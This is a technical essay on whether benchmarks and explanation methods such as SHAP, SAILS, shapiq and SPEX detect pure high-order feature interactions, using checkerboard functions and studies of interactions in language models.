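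Geneticists developed a test closer to the checkerboard. *GAMETES* (Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues, 2012) presents software that generates artificial data in which disease risk depends on n genetic sites together. The models are "pure" and "strict". *Detecting gene-gene interactions using a permutation-based random forest method* defines a pure model as one in which no single site has an effect, and a strict model as one in which no smaller subset of the n sites predicts the disease. A pure interaction on a checkerboard meets both conditions.

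Each site has three possible genotypes. If q is the frequency of the rarer gene variant a and p that of the common variant A, the genotypes AA, Aa and aa have frequencies p², 2pq and q², as *A classification and characterization of two-locus, pure, strict, epistatic models* explains. Because these frequencies are unequal, a simple odd-or-even rule usually leaves some lower-order effects. A pure model needs risks that cancel them. Here is one for two sites with q = 0.2:

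| | AA (64%) | Aa (32%) | aa (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AA (64%)** | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| **Aa (32%)** | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| **aa (4%)** | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The disease rate averages 20 percent in every row and column, so neither site alone predicts the disease. Both sites together explain only about 6 percent of the variance in who is ill, so a method could fail on such data because of noise. Running the method directly on a checkerboard function avoids this problem.

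### A chessboard with spectators

Konstantinov and Utkin (2021), in *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data*, tested their explanation method, AFEX, on a chessboard function two years before Bordt and von Luxburg used one. The function depends on two of its five features, and its cells have sides of length 2. AFEX trains several small neural networks for each feature. To explain a prediction, it generates points around the input and fits the model's outputs at those points with a weighted sum. The terms of the sum are the networks' outputs and the products of pairs of outputs from different features' networks.

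The points come from a window with sides of length 1, half the width of a cell. Around (1/2, 0), the only border crossing the window is in the second feature, so the function is locally a step in that feature. AFEX correctly returned a step for it and flat curves for the others. The paper's second point, (0, 1/2), is probably a misprint for a point near (0, 0). The paper describes it as near a corner where four cells meet, but (0, 1/2) is the mirror image of the first point and also lies on a single border. The published plot for the second point shows a clear pattern for the active pair and almost none for the other pairs.

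A randomly placed window of this size lies inside one cell a quarter of the time, crosses borders in only one feature half the time, and contains a corner a quarter of the time. A local method can therefore correctly report no effect, or a main effect, on a function that is a pure interaction over the whole board. A benchmark that requires the pair everywhere would score these correct answers as failures.

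The test also suits AFEX's format, because a two-way board is a constant minus half of s1·s2, which is a product of two one-feature functions. A three-way board requires a product of three such functions, which AFEX does not include.

### Functions whose high orders come with lower ones

Products are a common alternative to checkerboards, but their interactions are rarely pure. If k independent inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, effects of order j account for this share of the variance of x1·x2·…·xk:

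C(k, j) · 3^(k − j) / (4^k − 3^k)

For a product of seven independent inputs, each uniform on [0, 1], main effects and pairwise interactions each account for 36 percent of the variance, and the seven-way interaction accounts for 0.007 percent. An explanation that stops at pairs can therefore capture 72 percent of the variance. If the inputs are instead uniform on [−1, 1], the product is a pure seven-way interaction, but its average magnitude is only 1/128 of its maximum.

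*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) mixed pairwise and three-way interactions in one function. The method analyses one feature at a time, here x1. It measures how much the output changes as x1 crosses a short interval, then fits these changes with a sum of curves, one for each of the other features. If the curve for x4 isn't flat, x1 and x4 interact.

The basic test function has main effects, five pairwise interactions with x1 (such as x1·x2 and sin(π·x1·x6)), and three spectator features. A harder version adds x1·x2·x3, and the hardest also adds cos(π·x1·x2·x4) and x1²·x5·x6². Over 30 repetitions on the true functions, SAILS reliably detected the interacting features in every version, with slightly more false positives in the hardest.

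However, every feature in the added terms already interacts with x1 in a pair, so a method can identify all the right features without detecting a three-way interaction. The term x1·x2·x3 also accounts for less than half a percent of its function's variance. The added terms reduced performance more on a second task, in which SAILS classifies the form of each pairwise interaction. Its check for whether an interaction is a product of two one-feature functions became much less reliable, even for features outside the added terms.

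A three-way checkerboard would be a harsher test. The change in output as x1 crosses a border depends on s2·s3. A sum of separate curves for x2 and x3 can't fit that product, so SAILS would find no interactions. Heiß and colleagues recommend checking how well the curves fit, which would probably expose the failure.

### Answer keys that accept the wrong group

A test can contain high-order interactions and still not check whether a method finds them. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) generated 2,000 functions as sums of terms, varying the number of features, the number of terms and the number of features per term. They tested five methods that score single features, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near an input.

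Carmichael and Scheirer developed MatchEffects to compare these scores with terms that contain several features. It links terms and scores that share features, then compares the sum of the linked terms with the sum of the linked scores. If a function has a term in x1 and x2, the scores of the two features should add up to that term's contribution.

All five methods' errors grew with interaction order, though SHAP's were the smallest. But exact Shapley values would pass this test at any order. The Shapley values of the features in a separate part of a function always add up to that part's contribution relative to its average, and the researchers correct for the average. On a three-way board with output 1, for example, the three scores of 1/6 add up to the correct 1/2. SHAP's growing errors therefore probably come from estimation, not from its lack of a score for groups.

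The terms in the answer key also come straight from the formula. One of the paper's example functions contains log(x1·x4), which counts as an interaction even though, for positive inputs, it equals log x1 + log x4, a sum without an interaction.

*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) uses a different kind of test, which starts from coalition values. Its synthetic benchmark adds up 30 or 150 unanimity games, the kind of game that a checkerboard produces, for 15, 30 or 50 players. Each unanimity game is defined by a group of players. Group sizes range from 1 to a maximum of 5, 15 or 25, and a large group can be present without its subsets. The benchmark needs no trained model or background sample, so it isolates the error from sampling coalitions. The library also includes games based on trained models, and it stores the value of every coalition for those with up to 16 players,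 so exact scores are available for them too.

Muschalik and colleagues compared estimation methods against exact Shapley values and n-Shapley values of orders 2 and 3. On a seven-way game, the order-2 reference gives all 21 active pairs the same nonzero score. An estimator passes if it reproduces these scores, although a checkerboard test would count each of them as spurious. The comparison tests estimation well but doesn't measure whether an explanation recovers large groups.

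One of their measures, Precision@5, is the share of the five highest-scoring groups that an estimate gets right. Even a nearly perfect estimate can score poorly on it. If we rank only the pairs in a single seven-way game, all 21 active pairs tie for first place. Tiny random errors then determine the estimate's top five, and Precision@5 averages 5/21, or 24 percent. Such ties are less common in a sum of many games with different weights.

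A test can also reward pairs that do not interact. Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, proposes localized CBFI, which removes one or two features from the full set N:

main effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

interaction of i and j = v(N) − v(N without i and j) − both main effects

Oh tested the method on random forests trained on five kinds of function: a sum, XOR, a three-way product, a function in which one feature suppresses another, and one in which x1 and x2 interact only when x5 is positive. In balanced XOR, when the output is 1, removing either feature or both lowers the average output to 1/2, so the formulas give each feature a main effect of 1/2 and the pair an interaction of −1/2. But Oh reports main effects below 0.01 and a dominant interaction, possibly because positive and negative main effects cancelled when averaged over inputs, while the interactions were averaged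 as absolute values.

To compare methods, Oh divides the average absolute score of interacting features by that of non-interacting ones. On x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4 with noise, this "sensitivity" was 1,952.7 for localized CBFI, 41.9 for SHAP interaction values and 13.9 for the H-statistic. The first figure is 1.1716/0.0006, so rounding in the denominator alone allows any value from about 1,800 to 2,130. A larger problem is that, on a three-way checkerboard with exact values, localized CBFI gives every active pair a score of magnitude 1/2 and every other pair zero, so its sensitivity would be infinite even though no pair interacts on its own.

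### Scores that disagree about the same explanation

Another common score is the share of the variance in coalition values that an explanation reproduces. Suppose each feature joins a coalition with probability 1/2. On a k-way board, the value differs from 1/2 only if all k active features join. Let r_i be +1 if feature i joins and −1 if it does not. The indicator for "all k joined" is then

(1 + r1)/2 · (1 + r2)/2 · … · (1 + rk)/2

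Multiplying this out gives 2^k products of the r_i, one for each subset of the active features, all with the coefficient 2^−k. The products are uncorrelated, and each one except the constant has the same variance. An additive fit can match only the k products with a single factor, so the best one explains

k / (2^k − 1)

of the variance. Adding pairs raises the numerator to k + k(k − 1)/2.

| k | Best additive fit | With pairs | With all groups smaller than k |
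|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 86% |
| 4 | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| 7 | 5.5% | 22% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.4% | 99.9% |

On a seven-way board, an explanation can thus account for 99.2 percent of the variance even though it gives the seven-way group no score and all the scores it does give are spurious.

These percentages depend on the coalition weights. Muschalik and colleagues give more weight to very small and very large coalitions. With seven active features and no spectators, this raises the share for the best additive fit from 5.5 to 9.5 percent.

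Shapley values do much worse than the best additive fit because they have to add up to the full effect. With uniformly drawn coalitions, their squared error on a three-way board is 1.9 times that of always predicting the average, and on a seven-way board it is about 36 times that baseline.

The next table shows several scores for explanations of a three-way board with an output of 1. A negative share of variance means the explanation predicts coalition values less accurately than their average does. The "half-size triple" identifies the correct group but gives it 0.25 instead of 0.5, as an estimator that shrinks its scores might.

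| Explanation | Active features found | Exact group found | Three-way effect | Total spurious effect | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 of 3 | No | 0 | 0 | −14% |
| Shapley values | 3 of 3 | No | – | 0.5 | −90% |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 3 of 3 | No | – | 0.5 | 62% |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 3 of 3 | No | – | 1.0 | 81% |
| Half-size triple | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 71% |
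| Exact, order 3 | 3 of 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

Faith-Shap explains more variance than Shapley-Taylor but has twice the total spurious effect. It even explains more variance than the half-size triple, which reports only the correct group. The empty explanation scores perfectly on spurious effects because it reports nothing.

Finding the active features is the easiest of these tests, and the result means little if there are few spectators. With seven active features out of ten, choosing seven at random gets 70 percent of them right on average but finds all seven only once in 120 tries.

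An explanation can include every active feature and still describe the wrong function. Suppose, on a four-way board with an output of 1, it assigns 1/4 to {1, 2}, 1/4 to {3, 4} and zero to every other group. All four active features appear, no spectator does, and the scores sum to the correct 1/2. MatchEffects would link both pairs to the four-way term and find no error.

Neither pair interacts on its own, so the explanation includes a total spurious effect of 0.5, and it lacks the four-way effect. According to the explanation, removing feature 1 should lower the output from 1 to 3/4, because {3, 4} should keep its contribution, but the output falls to 1/2. When coalitions are drawn uniformly, the explanation's squared error is 1.6 times that of always predicting the average.

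On a checkerboard, a method that can score groups of k features should have to find the exact group, because partial credit for naming some of its features would hide a failure to find the whole group. The size of the group's estimated effect and the total spurious effect then measure how precise the estimate is. These measures are needed because the right group can have the highest score even when most of the total effect is spurious, as happens with small background samples.

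A method that cannot score groups of k features will fail the exact-group test however accurate its scores are, so evaluators should also compare its scores with the exact values of its own index at the same order. If an order-2 method matches those values on a three-way checkerboard, it has no estimation error and misses the triple only because its explanation order is too low.

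## Do real models contain interactions like a checkerboard's?

An explanation method that misses pure high-order interactions on a checkerboard could still work well in practice if real models rarely contain them. Schwenke and Atzmueller, who found that all 14 saliency methods they tested struggled with XOR gates, think such interactions are probably rare. They argue that an image class consists of certain parts appearing together (AND), chosen from many alternatives (OR), and that the parts seldom exclude each other, since a dog in a picture doesn't mean there is no cat. They expect text to be similar and call XOR "rather an exception than a common occurrence". They base this on how images and text are built, and did not measure how often XOR occurs in trained models.

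The difficulty of training supports their view. Greedy trees and gradient descent both struggle to learn high-order parity from data, so few trained models are likely to contain it.

But a model can produce a checkerboard's coalition values without computing XOR. Suppose it recognizes an object only if seven image patches are all visible. The value function then takes one value when all seven patches are present and another when any are blanked. A seven-way checkerboard with averaged replacements has the same structure, and in both cases the only nonzero Möbius coefficient above order zero is of order seven. The AND relations that Schwenke and Atzmueller expect to be common can therefore be pure high-order interactions too.

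### The average degree of interaction

Bordt and von Luxburg measured how much standard classifiers rely on interactions. Their measure is the average size of the groups in a model's decomposition, weighted by the absolute size of each group's effect:

average degree = E[ Σ |S|·|m(S)| ] / E[ Σ |m(S)| ]

Here E is the average over inputs and |S| is the number of features in group S. The published sums include the empty group, whose effect is the average output. Leaving it out gives a k-way checkerboard the expected degree of k, while including it gives k/2.

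They compared an additive model, which has no interactions by construction, with gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets: two US census tasks, the Iris flower data and German credit records. The degrees of the other models varied widely, but models with higher degrees were not reliably more accurate. The additive models did fairly well on all four datasets, although on the more complex ones at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate.

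The nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high degrees and tended to be less accurate than the additive models. Such a classifier predicts by a vote among the training rows most similar to the input. It selects those rows by their total distance from the input, so every feature can change the effect of every other. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that the model is still easy to explain by showing the rows that voted. A high degree therefore means that scores for small groups of features describe a model badly, but the model may still be easy to understand.

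A high average degree also doesn't mean that the model resembles a checkerboard, because many tiny high-order effects can raise the average. Suppose a model of ten features has ten main effects of 0.05 each, and each of the 252 groups of five features has an effect of 0.002. The average degree is 3, but the five-way effects account for only 4 percent of the sum of squared effects. If the effects are weighted by their squares, as in the sum of the total Sobol indices, the average degree is about 1.2. The nearest-neighbour classifier for commuting times was also far from a checkerboard, with one main effect hundreds of times larger than an eight-way effect for the same person.

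### What "order" means in studies of neural networks

Earlier work on neural networks used "order" in a different sense. In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2022) measured the joint effect of two features, averaged it over contexts containing m other features, and called m the order of the interaction. The networks they tested had strong interactions at very low and very high orders, but weak ones in between.

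This may sound like evidence that networks contain large checkerboards, but a high m does not require a large interacting group. On a three-way board with n features and averaged values, two active features have a joint effect of δ only if the context contains the third. That is true of a fraction m/(n − 2) of the contexts, so the average joint effect is

δ · m / (n − 2)

This is largest at the highest possible m, although only three features interact.

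Theoretical work since then has mostly studied the Fourier coefficients of the value function. ProxySPEX (Butler et al.) cites results showing that transformers have few large coefficients and that these are of low order.

### Interactions measured in language models

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX, which searches for large Fourier coefficients, to language models that classified film reviews or answered questions about a text. They replaced words or sentences with a mask token and recorded how the output changed.

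Some of the interactions they found are easy to interpret. In a film review, "never" and "fails" formed a double negative. For a question about a text of 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction was between the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In a version of the trolley problem where the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1 percent of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

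They report that the groups usually had fewer than five members and that only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent of the coefficients in the fitted explanations were nonzero. That percentage is a poor measure of how many interactions the models contain, because an input with 350 words has about 10¹⁰⁵ possible groups, and even a million interactions would be a tiny fraction of them. Butler and colleagues provide a more useful figure. They found that about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fitted explanation's accuracy in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

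The match with human annotations is weaker evidence of joint effects than the 128-sentence example suggests. Kang and colleagues scored each of the top ten interactions by the share of its sentences that the annotators had marked. A group made up entirely of marked sentences therefore gets a perfect score, even if it is incomplete. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) raises the related concern that the annotations are a flat set, while SPEX returns interactions. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

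There is better evidence that the models are not additive. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a regression that here gave each feature a single coefficient. As they added more coalitions, LASSO's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX's kept improving. With enough coalitions for both, LASSO's remaining error came from its additive format rather than its sample size. They also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that SHAP values could predict coalition values worse than a constant did. Exact Shapley values do the same on a checkerboard, but they would have predicted every coalition value perfectly if the models had been additive. Estimation error may explain part of SHAP's failure, since some inputs had hundreds of words.

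#### How often higher orders came with lower ones

Butler and colleagues also tested ProxySPEX's assumption that large high-order coefficients come with large coefficients for their subsets. They listed the largest coefficients for an input. For each group on the list, they removed one member at a time and calculated how often the remaining group was also on the list. For example, if the list is ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three groups score 1 (the empty group by convention), and {1, 3} scores 1/2 because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. The average is 7/8.

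On 20 samples from the sentiment and captioning tasks, this average was always above 80 percent. Single features raise it above what it would be for interactions alone, because removing a single feature leaves the empty group, which is almost always on the list. If a list of 200 groups contained the empty group, 150 single features and 49 pairs, the average would be 80 percent even if only 18 percent of the pairs' members were on the list.

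### What the searches could have missed

SPEX looks for a few small groups of interacting features, and ProxySPEX relies on hierarchy, so failing to find other kinds of interaction with either method does not show that they are absent. Butler and colleagues tested for hierarchy using SPEX, which does not assume it, so their result is not circular, but it is still limited by SPEX's focus on a few small groups.

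Both teams also checked their explanations on new random coalitions, 10,000 per input for SPEX and 1,000 for ProxySPEX. This check doesn't depend on how the explanation was found. If the search missed an effect in the model, the explanation will predict the wrong output for some of the new coalitions.

The check's sensitivity depends on the kind of interaction. Suppose the output has two parts, a main effect and the effect of a group of k other features, and each part can raise the output by 0.5. The group's effect is either AND, which occurs only when all k features are present, or parity, which occurs only when an odd number of them are. Each feature is present in a random coalition with probability 1/2. The table shows how much of the variance an explanation would miss if it left out the group.

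| k | Coalitions out of 10,000 with the whole group | Variance lost, AND type | Variance lost, parity type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,250 | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 313 | 11% | 50% |
| 7 | 78 | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.4% | 50% |

A good score on random coalitions is therefore strong evidence against a large parity-type effect of any order, but much weaker evidence against a large AND-type effect, even one that accounts for half the difference in output between the full and fully masked inputs.

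The other two findings don't rule out the AND type either. In the hierarchy test, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX until the explanation accounted for more than 90 percent of the variance. A single seven-way AND is a pure seven-way interaction in the Möbius sense, yet its Fourier coefficients up to order five account for 94 percent of its variance. Its full set of Fourier coefficients is also perfectly hierarchical.

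Testing coalitions closer to the full input would help. If each feature is present with probability 0.9, 48 percent of coalitions contain every member of a seven-feature group, and 35 percent contain every member of a ten-feature group. Both teams ran one test of this kind. They used each explanation to choose the features whose removal should change the output most, then removed those features and ran the model. Removing the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those chosen by LASSO. This shows that interactions matter near the full input, but not how large the interacting groups are.

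### Ten attention heads in GPT-2

Evaluating every coalition avoids assumptions about which interactions exist, but it is practical only for a small number of features. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, in the small version of GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They switched heads off by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one in all 1,024 combinations.

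The table gives results for six of the ten heads. A head's individual effect is its effect with the other nine off, and synergy is the extra improvement in the best combination. Head 4.11 is head 11 in layer 4.

| Head | Individual effect | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | −0.020 | 0.461 |
| 9.9 | −0.052 | 0.586 |
| 10.0 | −0.235 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | 0.222 | 0.430 |
| 8.6 | 0.467 | 1.348 |
| 9.6 | 0.153 | 0.038 |

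Aghilar and colleagues describe heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 as nearly invisible when tested one at a time. This is true of heads 4.11 and 9.9, which have little effect alone but a large one in the right combination. Head 10.0, however, has a larger individual effect than head 7.3, though a harmful one.

Seven of the circuit's ten heads have individual effects between 0.15 and 0.47. The circuit is therefore not a ten-way checkerboard, where all ten effects would be zero. But as with a checkerboard, you can't tell from the synergy scores how many heads have to work together.

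For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues report the largest positive and the largest negative joint effect over all combinations of the other eight heads. In a parity function of three or more heads, these two figures would be equally large, because switching another of the function's heads on or off reverses the sign of the joint effect. But in four of the six pairings of roles that they report, one of the figures is almost zero. For example, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated name, had a largest positive joint effect of 0.383 and a largest negative one of 0.003.

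This is evidence against parity and for the AND and OR relations that Schwenke and Atzmueller expect. However, the values are averages over many prompts, so opposite interactions on different prompts could have cancelled out. Calculating every Möbius coefficient from the 1,024 values would show the order of each interaction directly, but only for these ten heads, which the researchers chose because of their known roles in this task.

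Butler and colleagues studied a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on history questions. They used ProxySPEX to look for interactions among the attention heads in three early, three middle and three late layers. Interactions accounted for a larger share of the variance in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Since ProxySPEX relies on hierarchy, it could have missed parity-type interactions.

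### Interactions between personal attributes

Interactions can also occur between facts in a prompt, such as a person's gender and social class. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, looked for such interactions in 13 open language models. They described 10,000 imaginary Indian people by six attributes, including caste, religion and sexual orientation, and had the models answer 82 questionnaire items about each person. They fitted an additive regression to the answers and tested whether the answers about people with a given pair of attribute values differed from its predictions.

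On average, 22 of the 738 pairs tested (3.0 percent) showed an interaction in the nine personality and mental-health scores calculated from the answers, and 55 pairs (7.5 percent) showed one in the individual answers. On the nine scores, gender identity and sexual orientation had the strongest interaction in every model. The differences were small in questionnaire points. For instance, a typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points less anxious, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two attributes predicted.

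The test was sensitive enough for the low counts to be informative. When Rahul and colleagues added artificial interactions to data that had none, the test detected 84 percent of those whose size was one standard deviation of the additive model's residuals. But failing to flag a pair is weak evidence that its attributes don't interact when few people in the sample have both. The main test excluded 47 combinations of caste and class for this reason. When the researchers instead changed both labels in the same description, from a rich Brahmin to a poor working-class Dalit, they found a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models.

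This test could not detect a pure three-way interaction, even with unlimited data. The researchers assigned most attributes independently, so a balanced three-way parity would average out within every pair of attributes, leaving each pair exactly at the additive prediction. They list combinations of three attributes as future work. Their dataset may already be large enough for some of these, since three attributes with four equally common values each would give 64 combinations of about 156 people, well above their minimum of 50.
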